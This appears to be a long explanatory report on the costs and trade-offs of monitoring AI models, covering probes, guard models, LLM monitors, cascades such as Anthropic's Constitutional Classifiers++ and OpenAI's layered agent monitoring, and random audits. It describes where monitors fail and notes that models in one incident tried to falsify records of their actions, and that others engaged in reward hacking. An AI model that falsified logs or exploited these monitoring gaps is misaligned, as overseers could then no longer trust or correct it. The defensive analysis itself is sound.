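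Thresholds for LLM monitors can also be hard to adjust finely, because the monitors may return few distinct scores. *ConformalGuard* (2026) finds that Claude returned only 11 different scores and GPT-4o only 10. Moving the threshold from one score to the next may therefore add a large batch of flags.

A deployer can also choose a cut-off that guarantees a maximum error rate. *ConformalGuard* does this for false positives, and *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) does it for either false alarms or misses. Such a guarantee makes the workload more predictable, but the deployer still needs L and B to choose the rate. The guarantee also holds only if future traffic resembles the calibration data. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), cut-offs that flagged 1% of harmless prompts from one chat dataset flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of those from another. A deployer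 that budgeted for 10,000 flags could therefore receive up to 36,000.

### How the loss estimate drives the budget

Even when the probabilities are perfect, L is often a guess. Each tenfold increase in L lowers the threshold roughly tenfold, and the effect on the budget depends on how many cases lie between the old and new thresholds.

Suppose the deployer from the first section, which has a million sessions a week, 100 of them harmful, uses a calibrated monitor that sorts sessions into five groups. The monitor gives 150 sessions a 20% chance of harm, 1,500 a 2% chance, 10,000 a 0.2% chance, 50,000 a 0.02% chance and the rest about a 0.001% chance. A wrong block costs $10 and a perfect review costs $3.

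| Loss from a miss (L) | Review above | Sessions reviewed | Weekly cost of reviews | Harmful sessions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 3% | 150 | $450 | 30 |
| $1,000 | 0.3% | 1,650 | $4,950 | 60 |
| $10,000 | 0.03% | 11,650 | $34,950 | 80 |
| $100,000 | 0.003% | 61,650 | $184,950 | 90 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 1,000,000 | $3,000,000 | 100 |

Underestimating the average loss from a harmful session can be much more expensive than overestimating it. If the deployer assumes $1,000 when the true average is $10,000, it saves $30,000 on reviews but lets through 20 more harmful sessions, which cost $200,000, for a net loss of $170,000. If it assumes $10,000 when the true average is $1,000, it spends an extra $30,000 on reviews to prevent $20,000 of harm, for a net loss of $10,000. Underestimates are more likely when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few disasters account for most of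 the damage.

Overestimating L does more damage when the deployer has no reviewers and must either block a session or let it pass. With B = $10 and L = $1,000,000, the threshold is 0.001%, and the deployer would have to block at least 61,650 sessions a week to stop 90 harmful ones.

If an LLM monitor could review a session as well as a person for 3 cents, every review threshold in the table would fall by a factor of 100. At L = $10,000, running the monitor on all one million sessions would then be worthwhile, at a cost of $30,000 a week. That is less than human review of 11,650 sessions costs, and the monitor would also catch the 20 harmful sessions that the human reviewers never see.

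## What each kind of AI monitor costs to run

Three cents for a review by an LLM monitor was an assumption. The real cost depends on how much text the monitor reads, how much it writes and how often it runs:

cost = number of checks × (tokens read × input price + tokens written × output price).

Suppose a provider charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A monitor that reads a 3,000-token conversation once and writes a 20-token verdict costs 0.62 cents, nearly all of it for reading. If the monitor first writes 500 tokens of reasoning, the cost rises to 1.12 cents. Reading a 15,000-token record costs 3 cents, before any reasoning or verdict.

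Reading input is cheaper than writing output because the model has the whole input from the start. The chips can process thousands of input tokens in parallel, so they fetch the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from memory once for all of them. Output tokens come one at a time, because each depends on the one before, so the chips must fetch the weights again for each one. Providers can use each fetch for many users' requests at once, but they still usually charge several times as much for output as for input. This pricing suits monitors, which can read a lot and write very little.

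### A 50-step agent session

The number of checks affects cost much more when the monitor watches an agent. Suppose an agent works for 50 steps, and each step adds 2,000 tokens to its record. A monitor that reads each step once, in isolation, reads 100,000 tokens, which costs $0.20. But steps that look harmless individually can be harmful together, so the deployer may want the monitor to reread the whole record after every step. The monitor then reads 2,000 tokens at the first check and 100,000 at the last, for a total of 2,550,000 tokens, which costs $5.10. The cost of rereading grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a 100-step session would cost $20.20.

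Caching removes most of the difference. A model computes intermediate results for each token it reads, and if the provider stores them, the next check can reuse them and process only the new text in full. At a cached price of $0.10 per million tokens, the 2,450,000 reread tokens cost about $0.25 and the 100,000 new ones still cost $0.20, for a total of about $0.45.

A cache normally saves money only up to the first token that differs from the earlier text. Providers also delete caches after a while, so an agent that waits an hour for a long calculation may find its cache gone. A seemingly sensible way to cut costs can therefore raise them, as the third row of the table shows.

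| What the monitor reads | Tokens read | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step once | 100,000 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| The whole record, every 10 steps | 300,000 | $0.60 | $0.22 |
| The last five steps, at every step | 480,000 | $0.96 | $0.92 |
| The whole record, at every step | 2,550,000 | $5.10 | $0.45 |

A monitor that reads only the last five steps processes less than a fifth as much text as one that rereads everything, but with caching it costs twice as much, because its input starts at a different point each time. Checking the whole record every 10 steps is the cheapest option that gives the monitor full context, but the agent can take nine more steps before anyone notices a bad one.

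Suppose the agent's model has the same prices as the monitor and also uses caching, and the agent writes a quarter of the tokens in its record. Running the agent then costs about $0.68. Monitoring adds about 30% to that cost if the monitor reads each step once, 65% if it rereads with a cache, and 750% if it rereads without one. A monitor at a tenth of the price would reduce these figures to about 3%, 7% and 75%. How a deployer feeds text to the monitor can therefore affect the cost as much as which model it picks.

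The table excludes the cost of the monitor's output. Fifty short verdicts cost about a cent, but adding 500 tokens of reasoning to each raises the total to $0.26, more than 1.5 times the cost of the cached reading.

### Keyword rules and probes

Keyword rules are the cheapest monitors. A program searches the text for fixed words or patterns, such as the name of a nerve agent or a command that deletes a database, without using a language model. Rules work well on commands, where the dangerous part has to take a certain form for the computer to run it. They do badly on ordinary language, because users can paraphrase, switch languages or write in code, and because innocent requests often contain the same words. A list of hacking terms, for example, would mostly flag people defending their systems, because, as Kramár and colleagues point out, harmful cybersecurity prompts closely resemble common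 and valuable requests from defenders.

Probes come next, at least for a deployer that runs the model itself. They read the model's activations, so they can detect meaning, while keyword rules only match words. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared probes with text monitors on replies by Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The paper also counted the arithmetic operations that each monitor adds per interaction. Its best all-round probe scores every token, averages the scores over each run of 16 tokens and keeps the highest average, so a short dangerous passage still counts in a long text.

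The table shows results on 829 test replies. The researchers set each monitor's threshold on separate data, aiming to flag 1% of harmless replies. The third column, which is not from their study, applies their formula for text monitors (two operations per weight per token) to the 32-billion-weight model.

| Monitor | Added operations | Share of the model's own arithmetic | Harmful replies caught | Harmless replies flagged |
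|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 4.5 million | 0.00002% | 92.8% | 6.8% |
| Small guard model (4 billion weights) | 3.4 trillion | 12% | 95.1% | 2.1% |
| Fine-tuned LLM (7 billion weights) | 7.0 trillion | 25% | 92.8% | 0.2% |

The probe needs about 750,000 times less arithmetic than the guard model and catches nearly as many harmful replies, but it flags many more harmless ones. The probe and the fine-tuned LLM caught the same share of harmful replies, but the probe wrongly flagged 33 of the 483 harmless replies and the LLM flagged one. The exact rates are uncertain because the researchers had only 51 harmless replies for setting the thresholds, and harmless replies to jailbreaks are probably harder to judge than ordinary traffic. If the rates did carry over to a million harmless sessions, the probe would raise about 66,000 more false flags than the LLM. The probe itself costs almost nothing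 to run, but reviewing those extra flags would cost about $400 with an LLM monitor at 0.62 cents each, or nearly $200,000 with human reviewers at $3 each.

Testers who tried to fool the probes in *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* found that a message about taking a food delivery through an emergency exit set off a false alarm, presumably because of the word "emergency", while jokes about serious topics lowered the probes' scores. A probe's coverage also depends on what the deployer connects it to. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, a review of recent research, notes that Google DeepMind's probes read only what the user sends, and that known jailbreaks still got past every method the company tested more than 1% of the time. Neither those probes nor Anthropic's address a model that learns during training to evade them.

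The largest price gap comes from Goodfire, which sells tools for reading models' internals and so has an interest in the comparison. In October 2026 it put the cost of monitoring a million exchanges at about $185 with probes and $200,000 with an LLM judge, a difference of about a thousand times. The LLM figure is the more doubtful of the two. It equals 20 cents per exchange, enough to read 100,000 tokens at $2 per million. That might be right for a long agent session or an expensive judge. For the 3,000-token conversation above, an LLM monitor would cost about $6,200 per million conversations, which is more than 30 times Goodfire's price for probes.

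Goodfire's case for probes rests on what they detect as well as their price. Goodfire trained probes to detect reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by cheating at the task, and *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that the probes caught cases missed by LLM monitors reading the model's written reasoning. If that result holds elsewhere, a deployer might want probes even if LLM monitors were free.

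### Small guard models

A guard model is a small language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. It reads the whole text, which takes far more compute than running a probe, but it doesn't need access to the model it protects. Its main weakness is its small size, because the larger model may understand a request in a rare language or a homemade cipher that the guard cannot.

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic looked for something between the two. They trained monitors to recognise prompts seeking help with biological weapons, using about 70,000 synthetic examples, half of them harmless. One design copies the protected model's final layer, the last of the many stages of calculation a language model performs on each token, and retrains the copy as a classifier. Because the classifier reuses the results of the earlier layers, it adds only one layer of computation. Another design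 is a probe that keeps a running average of its scores, giving the newest token half the weight, and reports the highest average.

The retrained layer detected harmful prompts slightly better than a separate model using 25% of the protected model's compute. The probe did about as well as a separate model using 2%.

| Monitor | Approximate overhead |
|---|---|
| Separate models of four sizes | 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% |
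| One retrained layer | 4.25% (illustrative) |
| Running-average probe | 0.1% (illustrative) |

Anthropic did not disclose the details of its models, so the two figures marked "illustrative" are placeholders. The ordering is still reliable because one layer is a small part of a large model, but the 4.25% figure is too uncertain to use in a budget. The accuracy results also have a serious limitation, because the real jailbreak attempts in the test set were written to attack a different system. An attacker who could practise against the probe might do much better, perhaps more so than against a separate guard model, because the probe depends on the same activations that the attack manipulates.

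### LLM monitors

Anthropic also published the first widely cited overhead for a full system. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that its system added 23.7% to inference costs. The system used one language model to check prompts to the main model and another to check the main model's replies as it wrote them. Both checkers were trained from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Cunningham and colleagues give a similar figure, about 25%, for filtering prompts to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku.

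These numbers are now mainly of historical interest, because Anthropic's successor system, Constitutional Classifiers++, uses far less compute. They still show how an overhead of about a quarter arises: the monitor reads everything once and takes about a quarter as much compute to run as the main model. OpenAI's figure of 20% for its newest internal system is similar, but that system has several layers and monitors agents, so the similarity may not mean much.

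The extra money buys a monitor that can follow written instructions and weigh context. SecurityBrief reports that in standard use, OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents sees the full conversation history, including the agent's reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs. Such a monitor can detect when an agent's commands don't match its stated plan. The deployer can also change what the monitor looks for by editing a paragraph of instructions, whereas a probe would need new training data.

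An LLM monitor still depends on complete and accurate records. According to Goodfire, models that took part in the Hugging Face break-in tried to falsify the records of their actions. Even a very capable monitor will also miss a user who spreads a harmful project over several accounts if it reads only one session at a time.

### Investigating agents

The most expensive automated monitors are agents. They search through logs, open files, compare sessions and follow up on what they find, so deployers can't predict how many tokens they will use from the length of one record.

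*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that a small team at METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse material from the Hugging Face incident. The investigation covered about 1,300 agent transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million file fragments left behind by a message board. The spending works out to about $300 per transcript, although some of the money went on the fragments.

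Reading all 1,300 transcripts once would have cost much less, about $5,200 if they averaged two million tokens each and the price was $2 per million. Even if the transcripts were several times longer than that, most of the money went on rereading the evidence, asking new questions and writing up answers. A deployer can afford this kind of investigation after a major incident, but not at $300 for each of a million weekly sessions.

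Hall and Thompson write that, despite the money spent, the team still had doubts about whether its AI helpers were accurately reporting what the other AI agents had done. Checking those reports takes more tokens, more people or both.

### When the deployer cannot read activations

Many deployers rent a model through an API, an interface that takes in text and returns text. They can't see the model's activations, so they can't attach a probe to it. They can instead feed the finished conversation to a second model that they run themselves, and probe that one.

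Guan and colleagues tested this kind of replay by running conversations from a 1.5-billion-weight model and a 4-billion-weight model through Qwen2.5-32B and applying the probes they had trained on it. The probe itself still needed only a few million operations, but the activations no longer came from work the deployer had to do anyway. By the same formula as before, a 32-billion-weight model needs about 28 trillion operations to read an interaction of average length. That is eight times as many as the small guard model needs, and about 20 times as many as the 1.5-billion-weight model needs to process the same text.

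The probes were also mostly worse at detection. On the smaller model's conversations, the best probe roughly matched the fine-tuned LLM monitor. On conversations from the 4-billion-weight model, which reasons before it answers, the probe caught 56% of harmful replies and the LLM monitor caught 85%, though the LLM monitor also flagged about twice as many harmless ones. The probe caught fewer harmful replies even though the replay included the model's hidden reasoning, while the text monitors received only the prompt and the reply.

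Replaying everything through a 32-billion-weight model is an extreme case, and a smaller second model might still be worth probing. Goodfire did this for Rakuten, a Japanese internet company that wanted to detect personal information in text. It reports that probes on such a "sidecar" model cost 10 to 500 times less than common LLM judges of comparable accuracy, and that probing the sidecar scored 96%, against 51% for asking the same model directly. Both methods in the second comparison run the same model on the text, which suggests that a deployer already running a small guard model could sometimes get better results from it with a probe. But personal information is easier to detect than a disguised attack, and Goodfire had a commercial interest in the result.

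A deployer that can't access its model's activations should expect its cheapest monitor that understands language to cost about as much as a guard model. A company that serves its own model, or an open one, can use cheaper probes instead. A company that rents its model would need the provider to run the probes and share the scores.

### Costs other than tokens

Delay is often the first effect of monitoring that users notice. If a chatbot writes 50 tokens a second, a 500-token reply takes 10 seconds, and the user normally starts reading at once. If the deployer holds the reply until a monitor has checked all of it, the user waits those 10 seconds plus the time the monitor takes to finish. An agent that pauses for a two-second check at each of 50 steps takes 100 seconds longer.

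Monitors that use less compute tend to be faster too. Cunningham and colleagues note that probes and retrained layers can score a reply while the main model is still writing it, whereas a separate model lags by at least one round of computation. A small guard model can check prompts in parallel with the main model without delaying the first word of the reply. In Guan and colleagues' test of detection during writing, the probe typically raised its first alarm 14% of the way through a harmful reply, and the guard model 3% of the way through. The guard model also raised more false alarms, flagging 5.8% of harmless replies against the probe's 1.7%. A deployer can avoid delay by letting the agent continue while the monitor reads, but then loses the chance to stop the step being checked.

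Engineering costs favour LLM monitors, at least at low volumes. A deployer has to collect training examples for a probe, train and test it, and repeat much of that work whenever the main model changes. Guan and colleagues used 20,000 labelled examples for each probe. Suppose this work costs $100,000 a year in staff time. A deployer with 100,000 agent sessions a year could have an LLM monitor read every step once for $20,000, so the probe would be worth building only if it caught more. At 10 million sessions, the LLM monitor would cost $2 million and the probe would be much cheaper.

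Storage is a minor expense for text and a larger one for activations. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* reports that the activations from a single layer of a trillion-weight model take up about 33 terabytes for 3 billion tokens, even after compression. The text itself would fit in about 12 gigabytes. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, keeping the activations costs $660 a month. That is affordable for one layer, but the cost would add up quickly for dozens of layers and a few trillion tokens. Most deployers would do better to keep the probe's scores and discard the activations, though they then can't run a better probe over old traffic without paying to replay it.

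Storing conversations creates privacy risks. They may contain medical details, trade secrets or passwords, and the deployer has to protect them, limit who can open them and take responsibility for any leak. Sending them to an outside monitoring company adds another place they could leak from. Automated monitors can reduce part of the problem. OpenAI shows human reviewers only the interactions its monitor considers suspicious, which it argues limits how much they need to read. The benefit depends on the monitor's precision, because every false flag exposes an innocent person's conversation to a reviewer.

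The last cost, that of using scarce chips, may be the largest for big developers. Suppose a deployer's chips cost $1 million a week, run at full capacity and bring in $3 million in revenue. If monitoring adds 20% to the compute needed for each task, the same chips can do only about 83% (100/120) as much work for customers. The monitoring uses about $167,000 worth of chip time a week, which is close to its true cost if the deployer can buy more chips at the usual price. If it can't, the true cost is the $500,000 in revenue it gives up. For a developer's internal work, the loss is slower research, which is harder to put a dollar value on.

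Monitoring costs less when chips would otherwise be idle. At night, when fewer customers are online, a deployer might run an LLM monitor over the day's records for little more than the cost of electricity, if it can accept finding problems hours later. Investigators with urgent work can't wait for idle chips. According to Hall and Thompson, METR had to ask OpenAI repeatedly to raise its usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and finally to 400 million. At $2 per million tokens, the last limit would allow spending of $800 a minute, but a larger budget would not have let the team work faster until OpenAI made the capacity available.

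## Combining cheap and expensive AI monitors

Putting a probe in front of an LLM monitor saves most of the LLM monitor's cost, but the LLM monitor then never checks the harmful sessions that the probe misses.

### Cost and recall of a two-stage cascade

Let c₁ be the overhead of the first monitor, c₂ the overhead the second monitor would have if it read everything, and e the escalation rate. The overhead of the cascade is

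c₁ + e × c₂.

Suppose the first monitor is a probe that adds almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic to a second monitor, which would add 25% to inference compute if it read everything. Together they add about 5.5% × 25%, or 1.4%. On an inference bill of $100,000, the deployer pays about $1,400 for monitoring instead of $25,000.

The escalation rate in this formula is a share of compute, not of sessions. If escalated sessions are three times as long as the average session, they account for 16.5% of the compute, and the overhead rises to 4.1%. Because harm is rare, the escalation rate is almost the same as the probe's false positive rate, so halving the probe's false positives roughly halves the compute the cascade uses.

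The cascade saves much less compute if the first monitor's overhead isn't negligible. A deployer that can't read activations might use a small guard model with a 12% overhead as its first monitor. With the same escalation rate and second monitor, the cascade's total overhead would be 13.4%, about nine-tenths of it from the guard model.

A cascade also misses more harmful sessions than a single monitor. If each monitor catches 90% of the harmful sessions that reach it, the probe escalates 90 of the 100 harmful sessions in the first section's example and the LLM monitor flags 81 of those, so the deployer misses 19 instead of 10. Four such stages would catch only 66%.

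The cascade's recall depends on the LLM monitor's recall on the harmful sessions that reach it, which can differ from its recall on all harmful sessions. Suppose each monitor, tested alone, misses 10 of the 100 harmful sessions. If both miss the same 10, the cascade catches 90. If they miss different ones, it catches 80. Combining monitors that miss different sessions usually helps, but not when both must flag a session before anyone acts.

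The deployer can recover some of the lost recall by lowering the probe's threshold, but the cost rises quickly. In the table below, a million sessions cost 10 cents each to run, and the LLM monitor costs 2.5 cents per session and catches 90% of the harmful sessions it reads. The probe's recall figures are invented.

| Sessions escalated | Harmful sessions escalated | Harmful sessions caught | Cost of LLM monitor | Cost per additional catch |
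|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 | 63 | $250 | $4 |
| 5.5% | 90 | 81 | $1,375 | $63 |
| 20% | 97 | 87 | $5,000 | about $580 |
| 100% | 100 | 90 | $25,000 | about $7,400 |

If a missed session costs $100 on average, the deployer should escalate 5.5% of sessions. At $1,000, it should escalate 20%. At $10,000, it should drop the cascade and have the LLM monitor read every session. These figures don't include the cost of false flags, which would favour escalating less.

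### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a cascade that Anthropic built to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic developed it in three steps from an older system that used one classifier for prompts and another for replies.

They first replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt and then reads the reply alongside it as the model writes. This was harder to fool but used 50% more compute than the older system. They then put a classifier about a third of the size in front of it. The small classifier read everything and passed about 10% on to the exchange classifier. By the formula, the pair uses 33% + 10%, or 43%, of the compute the exchange classifier would use on all traffic. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that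 total, as the paper also reports.

Since the small classifier now used the most compute, the researchers replaced it with a probe that reads activations from every layer of the protected model. They trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd token would not cause a whole reply to be flagged. The probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the classifiers did. Because a flag here only triggers a second check, these errors are less serious than they would be if each flag led to a refusal.

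In the final system, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The system then combined the two scores, weighting the probe's at 55% and the classifier's at 45%. The probe and the classifier shared fewer errors than two classifiers did, and in tests the combination worked better than either alone. Combining scores helps only with escalated cases, because the classifier never scores the others.

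| System | Cost relative to the older system | Attack attempts | Serious weaknesses found | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline 40-fold saving in compute is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four systems. The saving is about 29-fold relative to the older system and eightfold relative to the cascade of two classifiers. The formula gives the same eightfold saving (43% ÷ 5.5% ≈ 8).

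The 3.5 in the table means that the new system uses 3.5% as much compute as the older monitoring system, not 3.5% of inference compute. If the older system added about 24% to inference compute, as Anthropic's published 2025 version did, the new one adds about 0.8%. The 1.4% calculated above is higher because it assumes a second stage with a 25% overhead, a figure the paper does not give. By either estimate, the cascade uses around 1% as much compute as the inference it monitors.

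The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment, in which a system scores real traffic without affecting users. Anthropic ran it on requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. At these rates, the system would escalate 55,000 of every million requests and refuse 500. The 2025 system, with a published refusal rate of 0.38%, would have refused 3,800. If each refusal were a mistake costing $10, avoiding the extra 3,300 would save $33,000, which could easily exceed the saving in compute.

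But most of that improvement did not come from the probe. The cascade of two classifiers already refused only 0.036% of requests, and adding the probe saved compute but caused about 140 more refusals per million requests. If all of those were mistakes costing $10 each, they would cost $1,400. Under the same 24% assumption, the probe cuts inference costs by about 5.8%, so adding it saves money overall only if the average request costs more than about 2.4 cents to run, and many short chats cost less.

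Anthropic had people try to get past the system for an estimated 1,736 hours in total. Each tester looked for a single method that would work on eight questions about weapons. Anthropic counted a method as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of them, each graded at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The testers found one such method, after 30 hours of work, but none that worked on all eight questions.

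Cunningham and colleagues call these the strongest results of any system they tested, but one serious weakness is too few to support a close comparison. If the final system were as easy to beat as the cascade of two classifiers, testers would find 1.7 serious weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none about half the time. Even at the older system's rate, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. It is safer to conclude that the probe cut compute use by seven-eighths with no sign of a loss in robustness.

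Such tests can also miss weaknesses. The testers Anthropic paid found no way to bypass the cascade of two classifiers that worked on every question, but experts outside that programme later found one, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### OpenAI's layered system

OpenAI monitors its own agents with a longer cascade, which it announced in August 2026 and described further in October. The cascade starts with activation probes, which run on every token the models generate, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and a deeper automated investigation. According to OpenAI, each layer is more sophisticated and uses more compute than the one before. They examine the agent's tool use, its reasoning where available and the full sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

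If a breach of a critical security boundary seems likely, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can clear the alarm within 30 minutes. Pausing in doubtful cases makes sense if a breach would do far more harm than interrupting a training run. But OpenAI allows up to 30 minutes for the alert itself, so an agent could continue for an hour after the system first detects a problem, taking 360 steps at a rate of one every 10 seconds. During that hour, OpenAI relies on sandboxes and network controls to limit the damage.

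OpenAI requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success) and for evaluations, if they involve tools and a model at least as capable as its Sol model. It also requires monitoring whenever tools are used by Astra, a stronger model that it believes may have critical hacking abilities. The estimate of roughly 20% overhead comes from these internal workloads, not from customers' chats. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a check for customers' agents that reviews reasoning and actions while the agent continues to work, and can stop the conversation. OpenAI warns that this check can miss problems or flag legitimate activity, and advises customers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

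An overhead of 20% is more than 10 times the estimates for Anthropic's chat cascade. One likely reason is that the later layers use more compute. Anthropic's second stage uses a small model to read an exchange once. An investigative agent may read a long record several times, so it can easily use more compute than the work it is investigating.

OpenAI's probes probably also escalate more often. Anthropic's cascade screens for requests for help with a few kinds of weapon, which rarely come up in ordinary conversation. OpenAI's must detect many kinds of unauthorised behaviour, and some of the work it monitors is legitimate hacking tests, where innocent sessions look much like harmful ones. Escalation also depends on the stakes, because a higher expected loss justifies lower thresholds at every layer.

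The table shows one way in which the layers could add up to 20%. All of its figures are invented except the total.

| Layer | Share of work that reaches it | Cost compared with running that work | Added overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probes | 100% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Model-based reviewer | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| Investigative agent | 2% | 400% | 8% |
| Deeper investigation | 0.2% | 2,000% | 4% |
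| Total | | | 20% |

In this example, halving the probes' false alarms would cut the total from 20% to about 10%, because the later layers run only when a probe flags something. Halving the reviewer's false alarms would cut it only to 14%. Improving the probes may therefore be the best way to reduce monitoring compute, even though they use almost none themselves.

Long cascades also need very high recall at each stage. For a cascade of four automated layers to catch 90% of harmful behaviour, each layer must catch about 97% of the harmful behaviour that reaches it. Lower thresholds would help the early layers do this but would also cause more escalations, so part of the 20% may be needed to keep recall high.

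### Choosing what to escalate

Anthropic's cascade escalates the exchanges with the highest probe scores. A cascade could instead escalate the exchanges where the probe's classification is least certain, on the theory that a second check is wasted on an exchange the probe has already classified correctly.

*Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* (2025) tests this second approach. The researchers trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, to recognise conversations in which a bad answer could do serious damage, such as requests for medical advice. The probes used about a million times less compute than LLM monitors of similar accuracy. At a 1% false positive rate, however, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best LLM monitor. The researchers conclude that neither should act alone when false flags affect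 users directly. They suggest running probes at false positive rates of 20% to 40%, where recall is much higher, and having a better monitor check the conversations they flag. If running that monitor on every conversation would add 25% to inference compute, running it only on flagged ones would add 5% to 10%.

In their cascade, the probe scores a batch of conversations, and those ranked closest to the middle go to an LLM monitor. The two monitors' scores are then averaged to give the final score for those conversations. For the same compute, this worked better than either monitor alone. It helped even when the LLM monitor was less accurate than the probe, because the two made different mistakes.

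This rule would fail on ordinary traffic if copied directly. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the middle of the ranking was close to the boundary between the two classes. If only 100 sessions in a million are harmful, the sessions in the middle are plainly harmless. A deployer that escalated the central 5% would send about 50,000 harmless sessions to the LLM monitor and almost none of the harmful ones, because a good probe would rank those near the top. The deployer has to centre the band on the probe score at which it would act if it had no LLM monitor.

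Google DeepMind's January 2026 study of probes for Gemini also supports calling an LLM only when the probe is uncertain. Kramár and colleagues found that pairing probes with an LLM prompted to act as a classifier gave the best accuracy in detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, while using little compute. They also found that ordinary probes do badly on long inputs. This is a particular concern in a cascade, because the LLM isn't called to correct a probe that is confidently wrong about a long document.

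*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi et al., 2026) proposes escalating cases by expected benefit instead of uncertainty. The benefit is the probability the expensive monitor assigns to the correct answer minus the probability the probe assigns to it. If the probe assigns 30% and the expensive monitor assigns 90%, the benefit is 0.6. The benefit is negative when the expensive monitor assigns the correct answer a lower probability than the probe does. Nobody knows the correct answer for live traffic, so the researchers use labelled examples scored by both monitors to train a second probe that predicts the benefit from the model's activations.

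Two of their examples show the difference. In one, the probe correctly classified a report on a wrist scan as low-stakes, while the expensive monitor classified it as high-stakes with near certainty. The uncertainty rule ranked the report 24th of 128 cases and would have escalated it under a 20% budget, replacing a correct answer with a wrong one. The benefit probe predicted a benefit of −0.66 and kept the original answer. In the other example, the probe wrongly classified a question about damaging someone's car as low-stakes, with high confidence. The uncertainty rule ranked the question 100th and did not escalate it, but the benefit probe did, and the expensive monitor classified it correctly.

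The method also lets a deployer limit the escalation rate in advance. The researchers test thresholds on held-out data, from strictest to loosest, and stop when they can no longer be 90% confident that the escalation rate will stay within the limit. The system can then decide on each case as it arrives, without ranking a batch first. Like guarantees on error rates, the limit may not hold if traffic changes.

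With a budget of 35%, the benefit rule improved accuracy by 2.8 percentage points and AUROC by 4.0 points over the uncertainty rule. AUROC is the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen high-stakes case above a randomly chosen low-stakes one. When the researchers used the benefit scores to rank batches, they got almost the same gains, which suggests that most of the improvement came from predicting benefit rather than from the new way of setting thresholds.

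The benefit rule also stops calling the expensive monitor when further calls no longer help. In one version of the experiment, the researchers used a small model as the "expensive" monitor, and it did worse than the probe overall. The uncertainty rule still used its whole budget on calls to that model, while the benefit rule left part of the budget unused.

The test conditions were very different from a real deployment. Only about 800 test cases remained after the researchers set aside the calibration data, and half were again high-stakes. The stronger of the two expensive monitors has more than 20 times as many weights as the model it was monitoring, so escalating 35% of the traffic would take at least seven times as much arithmetic as running the monitored model. The experiment compares ways of choosing which cases to escalate, and the gain could be larger or smaller if a chat service escalated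 only about 5% of its traffic, as it might.

Pona and colleagues' definition of benefit also treats all mistakes as equally costly. A deployer would do better to multiply the expected improvement in detection by the loss from a miss, and escalate when the result exceeds the price of the check. If a check costs 2.5 cents and a miss would cost $100, the check is worthwhile when it raises the chance of stopping harm by more than 0.025 percentage points. For an agent that could do $100,000 of damage, the required improvement is a thousand times smaller.

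### Random audits of unflagged traffic

Whatever rule a cascade uses, it gives the deployer no direct information about the harmful sessions that the first stage lets through, and victims seldom report them. The deployer can get some of this information by sending a random sample of unflagged sessions to the expensive monitor or to human reviewers. OpenAI evaluates its monitoring partly by auditing its internal traffic.

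The main purpose of an audit is to measure how many harmful sessions the probe misses. It catches few of them directly. If 10 harmful sessions slip past the probe in a week, a 5% audit reaches 0.5 of them on average, and in about 60% of weeks it reaches none. In the 1.4% cascade from the start of this section, the audit would add about 1.2 percentage points of overhead. Catching one more harmful session every two weeks may not be enough on its own to justify nearly doubling the monitoring compute.

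If the audit checks n randomly chosen unflagged sessions and finds no harmful ones, the deployer can be 95% confident that the share of harmful sessions among all unflagged ones is below about 3 ÷ n. This is because, when a share p of the unflagged sessions is harmful, the chance that all n chosen sessions are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n.

If an audit of 1,000 sessions finds nothing, the upper limit is 0.3%, which is 30 times the base rate in the example and so almost useless. A 5% audit of that week's unflagged traffic covers about 47,000 sessions and, if it also finds nothing, lowers the limit to 0.006%, or about 60 harmful sessions, when the true number is 10. To show in a single week that the number was no higher than about 10, the deployer would have to audit roughly 300,000 sessions, which would cost $7,500 with the 2.5-cent monitor or $900,000 with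 $3 human reviews.

Audits are much more informative when the deployer combines many weeks of results. Over 20 weeks, the 5% audit would reach about 10 of the 200 missed sessions. If it found exactly 10, the deployer would estimate 10 misses a week, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 18. Since the probe escalates 90 harmful sessions a week, its recall would be between 83% and 95%. That is precise enough for the deployer to judge whether the probe needs retraining, as long as neither the attackers nor the probe changed much over the 20 weeks.

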